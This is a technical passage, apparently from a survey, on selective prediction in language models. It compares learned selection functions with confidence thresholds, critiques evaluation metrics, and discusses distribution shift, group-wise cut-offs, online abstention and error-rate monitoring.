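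AURC depends heavily on the few most confident answers, because an error at the top of the ranking counts at every level of coverage. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area, while errors in all of the last six places add a total of only 0.262. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC and proposes replacing it with AUGRC, which averages, over coverage levels, the share of all questions that get a wrong released answer. AUGRC is useful for comparing different models. But when functions rank the same answers, AUGRC depends only on the sum of the wrong answers' positions. Without ties, the same is true of the AUC, so the two measures always agree and reporting AUGRC as well adds no information.

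AURC also treats all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage while one does more harm, because its most serious errors come earlier in the ranking.

The Brier score measures both ranking and calibration. In the trivia test by Terven and colleagues, the learned function's raw Brier score was 0.153 better than that of the model's own true-or-false judgement. Recalibrating both reduced the difference to 0.035, so more than three quarters of the raw advantage came from calibration.

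The average score at a stated penalty, which many papers call utility, is closest to what an operator cares about. But it applies only to that penalty, and it depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. Terven and colleagues' threshold averaged −0.0752 with the raw score and 0.0242 after recalibration. Comparing the learned function with the raw-score threshold would have made its advantage look more than six times too large.

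### The trivia test in detail

Terven and colleagues met most of these conditions. Every selection function judged the same answers, and the team recalibrated each one on the same 500 questions. They tested three training runs of the learned function at two settings of the target t, 0.65 and 0.85. These are the averages over both settings:

| Selection function | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
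|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the recalibrated judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.0242 |
| The same judgement, refitted with the training labels | 20.1% | 23.0% | 0.0241 |
| Learned function | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.0425 |

The middle row is the control, a logistic regression that gives the old score the same access to labels as the learned selection function. It did not improve on the old score, because refitting the score this way cannot change the order of the answers.

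The learned function's improvement over the threshold looks too consistent to be luck. Its average score was higher by 0.0189, 0.0196 and 0.0164 in the three training runs. Terven and colleagues resampled the questions and the runs 10,000 times, using the same draws for both functions, and got a 99% interval of 0.0104 to 0.0259 for the difference. They used 99% because they had planned five comparisons and split a 5% chance of error among them. With only three runs, the interval is a poor guide to how much training results vary.

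The averages hide two quite different results:

| Target | Selection function | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Threshold | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.0482 |
| 0.65 | Learned function | about 41% | 16.2% | 0.0772 |
| 0.85 | Threshold | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0002 |
| 0.85 | Learned function | 20.9% | 11.3% | 0.0078 |

The two methods had almost equal coverage at 0.65, so this setting gives the clearest evidence in the experiment. The threshold released 804 answers, 185 of them wrong, while the learned function released about 820, about 133 of them wrong. Nearly four fifths of the gain in average score came from this setting.

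Most of the learned function's gain in coverage came from the 0.85 setting, where the threshold released only two answers. The fall in selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5% therefore compares the two methods at different levels of coverage. The threshold's 23.0% comes almost entirely from the 0.65 setting, while the learned function's 14.5% also includes the safer answers it released at 0.85.

A smaller test on 200 of the questions suggests that a badly placed cut-off, which may have contributed to the threshold releasing only two answers out of 2,000, is not the only problem. With the cut-off at 0.75, the threshold released 47 answers, of which 8 were wrong. The learned function at the same cut-off released 67 on average, of which about 7 were wrong. The threshold's 83% accuracy would also have lost points at t = 0.85. These numbers are small, but they agree with the main result.

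### Was the grading fair?

Exact matching labeled the answers for both training and testing, so the learned function could have improved its score by predicting which correct answers are worded like the reference. The logistic control cannot rule this out because its inputs do not include the wording.

Half of the 150 responses in the human review came from TriviaQA, and the reviewer overturned 21 of the "wrong" labels there. With the corrected labels, the learned function's advantage in average score fell only from 0.0183 to 0.0180, with a 99% interval of 0.0103 to 0.0256. But all the other answers kept their exact-match labels. There was also only one reviewer, who saw the reference answers and ChatGPT's proposed labels. The review makes it less likely that grading errors explain the result, but it covered too few answers to rule them out. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen released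 answers from each function would be a better test.

### Training the model itself

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning with three runs of each. The versions differed in the number of responses compared as a group during training (four or eight), the number of targets each question appeared with (one or three), and whether the penalty followed the target in the prompt or stayed fixed at 0.75.

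Each change helped on average, but all three 99% intervals included zero. Making the penalty follow the target had the largest average effect, 0.036, but it raised the score in only two of three runs, by 0.051 and 0.075, and lowered it by 0.019 in the third. The best version had an average score of 0.0091, with 27.6% coverage and a selective risk of 22.1%. This was much better than stating the target in the prompt without any training, which averaged −0.1412, but worse than the recalibrated threshold. The twelve runs took almost 24 hours and used about a quarter as many questions as the learned selection function, which took under two hours.

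Stronger evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They tested three existing methods of training a model to abstain against thresholds on a model without that training, always at equal coverage. The tests used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The strongest of the three methods, TruthRL, scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. Its average selective risk was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for a threshold on semantic entropy.

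Training changes the answers as well as the abstentions, so Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. Let e be the original model's error rate, g the share of all questions that training corrected, minus the share it spoiled, and d the share of abstentions on questions that the original model got wrong. At coverage c,

selective risk = (e − g − (1 − c)d) / c.

With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, e was about 39.8% and c was 72.7%. The value of d was 86.2% for TruthRL and 86.8% for semantic entropy, so TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain. But TruthRL had also corrected a net 4.5% of the answers, which gave it a selective risk of 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for semantic entropy. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and question set, d was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy.

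Nearly all of TruthRL's advantage therefore came from better answers, much as Feng and colleagues found for SelectiveNet. Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models for accuracy alone and added a probe to decide which answers to release. This combination had a lower selective risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average, and the operator could still choose the coverage. TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when they retrained it with a different reward for abstaining.

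### Trained probes against untrained scores

The same experiments directly compare a learned selection function with an untrained one. The learned function is a probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations at the end of its answer, fitted to thousands of labelled answers for each question set. The untrained one is semantic entropy over ten extra samples. The table shows selective risk averaged over the nine combinations, with coverage matched to each abstention-trained model. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to add a statement of whether it is sure of its answer, and UCPO is another reinforcement learning method.

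| Coverage taken from | Original model, entropy | Original model, probe | After accuracy training, entropy | After accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

On the original models, training the probe on labels gave it no advantage over semantic entropy, which did as well or slightly better. After accuracy training, the probe was ahead by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Accuracy training often weakened the untrained scores, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, while the probe kept most of its accuracy because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the new model. An automatic judge labeled the test responses. It agreed with people on 91% of 300 responses, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it had marked a correct answer wrong.

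Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, ran a similar comparison with much less data. They fitted each probe to 700 labelled questions, and it saw the model's activations before the answer began. They also fitted a logistic regression that combined the probe with semantic entropy. The AUCs on TriviaQA were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combination |
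|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The probe clearly outperformed the threshold only with Qwen. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, and the probe could distinguish some of the right ones from the wrong ones.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the probe with an entropy score generally improves on the entropy score alone. That holds for the entropy scores that take less compute, but the combination had a higher AUC than full semantic entropy in only 5 of 12 pairings of model and question set. This is odd, because the regression could have matched semantic entropy by giving the probe no weight. A likely reason is that they fitted the regression to the same questions they had used to train the probe, which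 made the probe look better than it was. They call this bias mild. The test sets had only 150 questions each, so some of the losses may be chance.

Their results also include a case on real data where AUC and AURC rank two methods differently. For Ministral on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, semantic entropy had the better AUC (0.811 against 0.791), but the combination had the better AURC after subtracting the area for a perfect ordering (0.114 against 0.132).

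In the multiple-choice test by Salem and colleagues, the simplest score did best. With Qwen3-4B, science questions and a 10% target, a threshold on the probability of the chosen option released 84.9% of answers. A trained combination of several scores released 77.2% at the same selective risk of 7.0%, and a trained probe released 5.0%. Salem and colleagues attribute the probe's result to poor calibration, but they set its cut-off from labelled data, so only its ranking of the answers should matter, and that ranking was presumably poor. The model got only 12.6% of the questions wrong before any abstention, which left few errors for a better selection function to catch.

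Trained methods seem to work better than untrained scores on long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes that flag invented names and other details as a model writes. Simple probes had AUCs above 0.85, and no untrained score exceeded 0.76. However, the paper tested finding errors within a text, not deciding whether to release a whole answer.

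A trained score's advantage can depend on how a test pools its questions. In *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026), trained scores clearly beat average token probability when the AUC covered all questions together, but the gains were less consistent when every taxonomic rank, such as genus or family, counted equally. A trained score can do well on the pooled AUC by learning which ranks are hard. This helps an operator who uses a single cut-off, but only while the mix of questions stays the same.

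### What separates the cases

The strength of the baseline is probably the main explanation. Terven and colleagues compared their learned function with the model's true-or-false judgement, which is often a weak score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, switching from that judgement to semantic entropy lowered selective risk by about 5 points at 78% coverage, without training. Terven and colleagues' learned function lowered it by 6.8 points at about 41% coverage. The two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that semantic entropy might have achieved much of the same gain. It would have needed about ten more answers to every question, whereas the learned function needs one scoring pass. Yang and colleagues' maths test also found the trained decision only slightly better than agreement among five answers, and its main advantage was that it needed less computation.

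Performance also depends on the amount of training data and the inputs. The probes trained on 700 labels used only the question and usually performed worse than semantic entropy. The probes trained on thousands of labels also used the answer, and they matched or outperformed it. Training a selection function helps most with errors that the model repeats in every sample. An operator who fine-tunes a model for accuracy should retest the old confidence score afterwards.

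### A checklist for claimed improvements

- Both selection functions judged the same answers. If training changed the answers, the comparison separates better answering from better abstaining.
- The baseline is the best of several untrained scores, including agreement among samples if the operator could afford it.
- A control gave the baseline the same labels, and the gain is large enough to pay for the labels that training used up.
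- Any model that combines scores learned from predictions on questions that its component scores had not seen.
- The paper reports selective risk at equal coverage, or coverage at equal risk, near the point where the operator will run the system.
- Results appear separately for each target, with the number of released answers. A selective risk of zero means little if the system released two answers.
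- The intervals come from resampling the same questions for both functions, and the paper reports every training run.
- Someone has checked a random sample of the test labels by hand, especially if the learned function trained on labels from the same automatic grader.
- The test questions resemble the ones that users will ask. Terven and colleagues' learned function beat the threshold on TriviaQA but scored worse than always abstaining on NQ-Open.

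## Using a selection function when the questions change

A risk guarantee assumes that answers released later are as likely to be wrong as those in the certification sample, so it may no longer hold if users start asking different questions. Recent guarantees, such as the one Wang, Ye and colleagues prove for SC-LEC, still need this assumption.

A change in the mix of familiar questions is enough to break a guarantee. Suppose a support system has a 10% target and a fixed cut-off, and handles routine and technical questions:

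| | Certification sample | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 880 released, 44 wrong (5%) | 600 released, 30 wrong (5%) |
| Technical | 120 released, 30 wrong (25%) | 400 released, 100 wrong (25%) |
| All | 1,000 released, 74 wrong (7.4%) | 1,000 released, 130 wrong (13%) |

The sample gives an upper bound of 8.9% at 95% confidence, so the cut-off passes. Six months later the selective risk is 13%, although the released answers of each type are as accurate as before. The system misses its target whenever more than a quarter of the released answers are to technical questions.

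A cut-off on the true correctness probability would not have this problem, because Chow's rule limits the error probability of every released answer. The certified cut-off meets the target only on average, because routine answers with a low error probability offset technical answers with a higher one.

Some changes affect more than the mix of questions. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) distinguishes unfamiliar images of known classes from images whose true class is not among the classifier's options. Any prediction the classifier gives for the second kind is wrong, however high its score. A language model is in a similar position when users ask about events after its training data ends.

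### Patterns that do not carry over

A learned selection function uses any pattern that predicts the model's errors on the training questions, including patterns that hold only for those questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's hidden states reveal early in its reasoning that the final answer will be right. Once the comparison accounted for question difficulty, the hidden states added little across different questions, though they still helped to separate two answers to the same question. A probe that has mostly learned to recognise hard questions may not recognise them in a new subject. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in maths, but not consistently to other domains.

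In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a selection function that included a measure of how unfamiliar each question was, using language models that choose among listed options. The function trained on two examples of unfamiliar data and learned that models usually answer unfamiliar inputs wrongly. This rule held for some new tasks, such as those with many options, but not for an easy one. It also missed knowledge questions that looked familiar but that the model got wrong with high confidence. The researchers removed the measure from the function.

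The remaining function, a logistic regression on uncertainty and answer-format signals, still failed less often than a simple threshold when the data changed. It exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for a threshold on the highest probability. Both cut-offs came from the same certification procedure. A learned function is therefore not always more fragile than a simple threshold, though counting failures favours whichever function releases fewer answers.

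### From TriviaQA to NQ-Open

Terven and colleagues trained and recalibrated their learned function on TriviaQA, then used it on 500 NQ-Open questions without refitting anything. These are the results, with the last three rows averaged or pooled over the targets t = 0.65 and t = 0.85:

| Measure on NQ-Open | Threshold on the model's judgement | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.787 |
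| Brier score | 0.237 | 0.172 |
| Coverage | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Selective risk | 63.6% | 43.0% |
| Average score | −0.0308 | −0.0120 |

The learned function and the confidence threshold both scored worse than always abstaining, but the learned function's ranking transferred fairly well. Its AUC fell by 0.065 from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, half as much as the threshold's, so its lead in AUC grew.

The larger problem was probably the scale of the scores. With the raw judgement as the score, 35.7% of released answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 70.4% on NQ-Open, so right answers seem to have been much rarer on NQ-Open. A change in accuracy can make the old recalibration map wrong even if the scores still rank the answers correctly, as can also happen after a model update. For example, if accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, a score that used to mean an 80% chance of being right could mean a 53% chance. Terven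 and colleagues did not refit the map on NQ-Open, so nobody knows how much of the loss refitting it with a few hundred new labels would have recovered.

Strict grading also explains part of the loss. The reviewer checked 75 NQ-Open responses and overturned 19 "wrong" labels. With those corrections, the learned function's average score rose to −0.0040, with a 95% interval from −0.0152 to 0.0064. It may have roughly matched abstaining, but there is no evidence that it did better.

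### What examples from outside can add

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied the same problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using BERT, an earlier language model that picks its answer out of a passage. They trained it on SQuAD and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. Their selection function was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the passage length, the answer length, and the model's five highest probabilities.

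They trained one version of the selection function on 3,200 SQuAD examples, and another on 1,600 SQuAD examples and 1,600 from an outside dataset that was always different from the one in the test. The table shows the highest coverage at two levels of accuracy, averaged over the 20 possible pairs of outside datasets.

| Selection function | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
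| Random forest, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Random forest, SQuAD and outside data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Most of the gain came from the selection function itself, and the outside examples added 2 to 3 points. They helped most when they resembled the test data. For example, TriviaQA examples helped with SearchQA because both datasets use passages from web searches. No outside examples helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps to answer.

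The threshold did badly because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in different datasets. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. Passage length helped the forest adjust for this, partly because it varies so much between datasets, and removing it cut coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. The forest was hardly better than the threshold when the test questions all came from SQuAD, or all from outside, so it had probably learned in large part to tell familiar passages from unfamiliar ones. Passage length would be of little help with a new source whose passages were as long as SQuAD's.

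These coverages use the best cut-off for each test set, which nobody knows in advance. They show that the forest ranked answers better, but not that a cut-off chosen beforehand would have kept accuracy at 80%.

Later results were less encouraging. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) tested similar functions on 17 datasets. The gains over a threshold on the highest probability were small on familiar data and negligible on unfamiliar data. On questions designed to fool models, the learned functions did worse than the threshold. A version that read the whole text instead of a few features did worse in nearly every test.

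This does not quite contradict Kamath and colleagues, because Varshney and colleagues trained their functions only on familiar examples and tested each outside dataset separately. Kamath and colleagues also found almost no gain when they tested outside datasets separately. The case for training a selection function is strongest when an operator expects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions and can label some of the unfamiliar ones.

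### Guarantees within groups

In the support example, the overall selective risk is exactly 10% when answers to technical questions make up a quarter of those released, but 25% of those technical answers are still wrong. Setting a separate cut-off for each group addresses both this higher error rate and changes in the mix of questions. If every group meets the 10% target, any mixture of them does too, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same.

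Setting a separate cut-off for each group requires labelled answers from every group. Salem and colleagues try to reduce the labelling needed by arranging the groups in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and difficulty levels within each subject. Their method divides the 5% chance of being wrong among the groups, so each of five groups gets 1%. It first checks an answer against the cut-off for its narrowest group. If the answer fails, or that group has no certified cut-off, the method checks it against the cut-off for the next group up.

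The broader group's cut-off has to be set using the answers that the narrower groups did not release, because those are the answers it will decide on. These tend to be answers to harder questions, so the cut-off has to be stricter than one based on all the group's answers.

A group with fewer than 30 labelled examples uses the cut-off of the broader group above it. With five groups, 30 is too few, because certifying a 10% error target with a 1% chance of being wrong takes at least 44 released answers with no errors. Using the broader cut-off also weakens the protection, because it limits only the average error over all the answers it releases, and a small group can still have a much higher error rate. The proof also has a gap, because the method tries 100 cut-offs and picks the loosest one that passes without correcting for the number tried.

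Salem and colleagues tested a change in the mix of questions by setting the cut-offs on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then making half of the test questions hard. The table shows how often selective risk exceeded 10% for a simple version with one cut-off per difficulty level and no hierarchy.

| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% of trials | 0% |
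| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The difficulty levels were based on the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they were based on another model's confidence, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

As in the test without a change in the mix, most of the benefit came from releasing fewer answers. At equal coverage, the full hierarchy protected the worst group no better than a single threshold for Qwen and Llama. It did better only for Gemma, where the worst group exceeded the target in 5.4% of trials, compared with 8.6% for the single threshold. The hierarchy's practical advantage is that it finds a safe coverage by itself, whereas the single threshold had to be set to match the hierarchy's coverage.

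### Learning from feedback on released answers

A system in use can also adjust its cut-off as feedback arrives. The difficulty is that users can only judge the answers they see. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, propose a method for this called ExAUL. The scoring function can be any fixed one, and for each question the system does the following:

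1. It draws a cut-off at random from 1,000 candidates, favouring those that have done well so far.
2. If the answer's score reaches the cut-off, the user sees the answer and marks it right or wrong.
3. If not, the user sees "I don't know", and the system never learns whether the answer was right.
4. The system updates its preferences among the cut-offs.

One piece of feedback applies to many cut-offs. Suppose an answer scores 0.7, the system draws a cut-off of 0.5, and the user marks the answer wrong. Every cut-off up to 0.7 would have released the same answer, so the loss applies to all of them. If the system had drawn 0.8, it would have abstained, and it could record an abstention for every cut-off above 0.7.

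A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of λ/(1 + λ), and an abstention has a loss of (1 + λα)/(1 + λ), where α is the target and λ is a large constant. For 30,000 questions and a 10% target, λ is about 173, so the loss is 0.99 for a wrong answer and 0.105 for an abstention. These are almost exactly the losses in Chow's rule with c just above the target.

The guarantee uses regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single cut-off in hindsight. One of the candidate cut-offs always abstains, so the system's total loss can exceed the loss from always abstaining by at most the regret. Rearranging this gives

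wrong released answers − α × released answers ≤ [released answers + (1 + λ) × regret] / λ.

Lee, Jung and Park set λ to √T for T questions and prove that regret grows no faster than √T, so the excess errors per question shrink towards zero as T grows. The bound requires no assumption about where the questions come from and holds even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the system's earlier decisions.

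However, the proven limit on selective risk is loose for realistic numbers of questions. With 30,000 questions, a 10% target, 50% coverage and 95% confidence, the limit is about 24%. Bringing it within one percentage point of the target would take about six million questions.

The measured results are much better than that. In streams of 60,000 questions that mixed TriviaQA with Natural Questions, which is harder, selective risk was:

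| Share from Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, steady mix | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4, all of TriviaQA first | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steady mix | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all of TriviaQA first | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The method mostly missed its 10% target when the harder questions were in the majority. Error rates also differed by dataset, at roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA, because both used the same cut-off. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 turns, selective risk fell to about 11%, compared with 19% when the system answered everything.

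A certification sample supports a claim before launch about the error rate in every later period, provided that the questions stay the same. ExAUL's guarantee allows the questions to change, but it covers only the error rate across all answers released so far. If 1,000 answers released in a bad week are 30% wrong and the other 9,000 are 7% wrong, the overall error rate is 9.3%, which meets a 10% target. The system also learns by giving real users wrong answers.

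The guarantee also depends on honest and complete feedback. In the experiments, a language model graded every released answer and agreed with people on about 92% of a sample. Real users often ask because they do not know the answer, so they will miss some errors, and the system will then release too many wrong answers.

### What to monitor

Some warning signs can be detected without labels, such as a change in coverage, in the mix of topics or in the answers. Saeed and colleagues tested a detector that compares how often the model chose each option in its latest 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. It caught 95% to 99% of the changes in how common each option was, while detectors based on confidence or on the input text missed them. But such alarms only show that the questions have changed, and the error rate may still be the same.

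Measuring the error rate requires labels, but an automatic judge can reduce the number needed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct a judge's verdicts using a small sample that people have checked. Suppose the judge marks 6% of all released answers wrong. On 200 answers that a person also checks, the judge marks 7% wrong and the person marks 10% wrong. The corrected estimate is 6 + (10 − 7) = 9%.

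Their method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since launch exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checks, so a team can check every week without raising the chance of a false alarm above the stated limit. This limit holds no matter how poor the judge is, but a poor judge delays the alarm.

An error rate averaged since launch reacts slowly to a sudden change. If the rate is 5% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 10 weeks to reach 7%. Operators should also check the error rate separately for recent weeks and for each important group. They should label a small random sample of withheld answers too, because they cannot tell from feedback on released answers whether the system has started withholding too many.

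### Refitting, recertifying and falling back

After an alarm, a stricter cut-off can limit the damage until new labels arrive. Saeed and colleagues certify one cut-off on familiar data and another on examples of changed data, and use the stricter of the two after an alarm. This is only a precaution, since neither sample represents the new questions. The right repair depends on what the new labels reveal:

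| Finding on new labelled answers | Response |
|---|---|
| The mix has changed, but accuracy within each type has not | Keep the function and certify a new cut-off on the new mix |
| The function still ranks well, but its probabilities are wrong | Refit the recalibration map, then certify a new cut-off |
| The function ranks no better than the best untrained score | Certify a threshold on that score, and retrain the function when there are enough labels |
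| No cut-off passes | Abstain on the affected questions |

A selection function needs new labels when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old cut-off, selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new cut-off reduced the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A prompt in more formal language made almost no difference.

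They also measured how many new labels it takes to move to a new dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B and a 10% target, a cut-off from the old dataset released 29% of answers on the new one. Cut-offs based only on new labels released nothing with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Adding the old labels to the 500 new ones reduced the share released from 70% to 42%, so an operator with a hundred or more new labels may do better without the old ones.

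If a team recertifies the cut-off every month with a fresh sample at 95% confidence, the chance of using at least one unsafe cut-off during the year could reach 46%. The team can keep that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% allowance among the twelve months, but it then needs more labels each month.

A simple threshold is a useful fallback because every new label can go towards certification, but the NQ-Open results show that keeping the old cut-off is not safe. Certifying a new cut-off for a 10% target error rate at 95% confidence requires at least 29 released answers with no errors.
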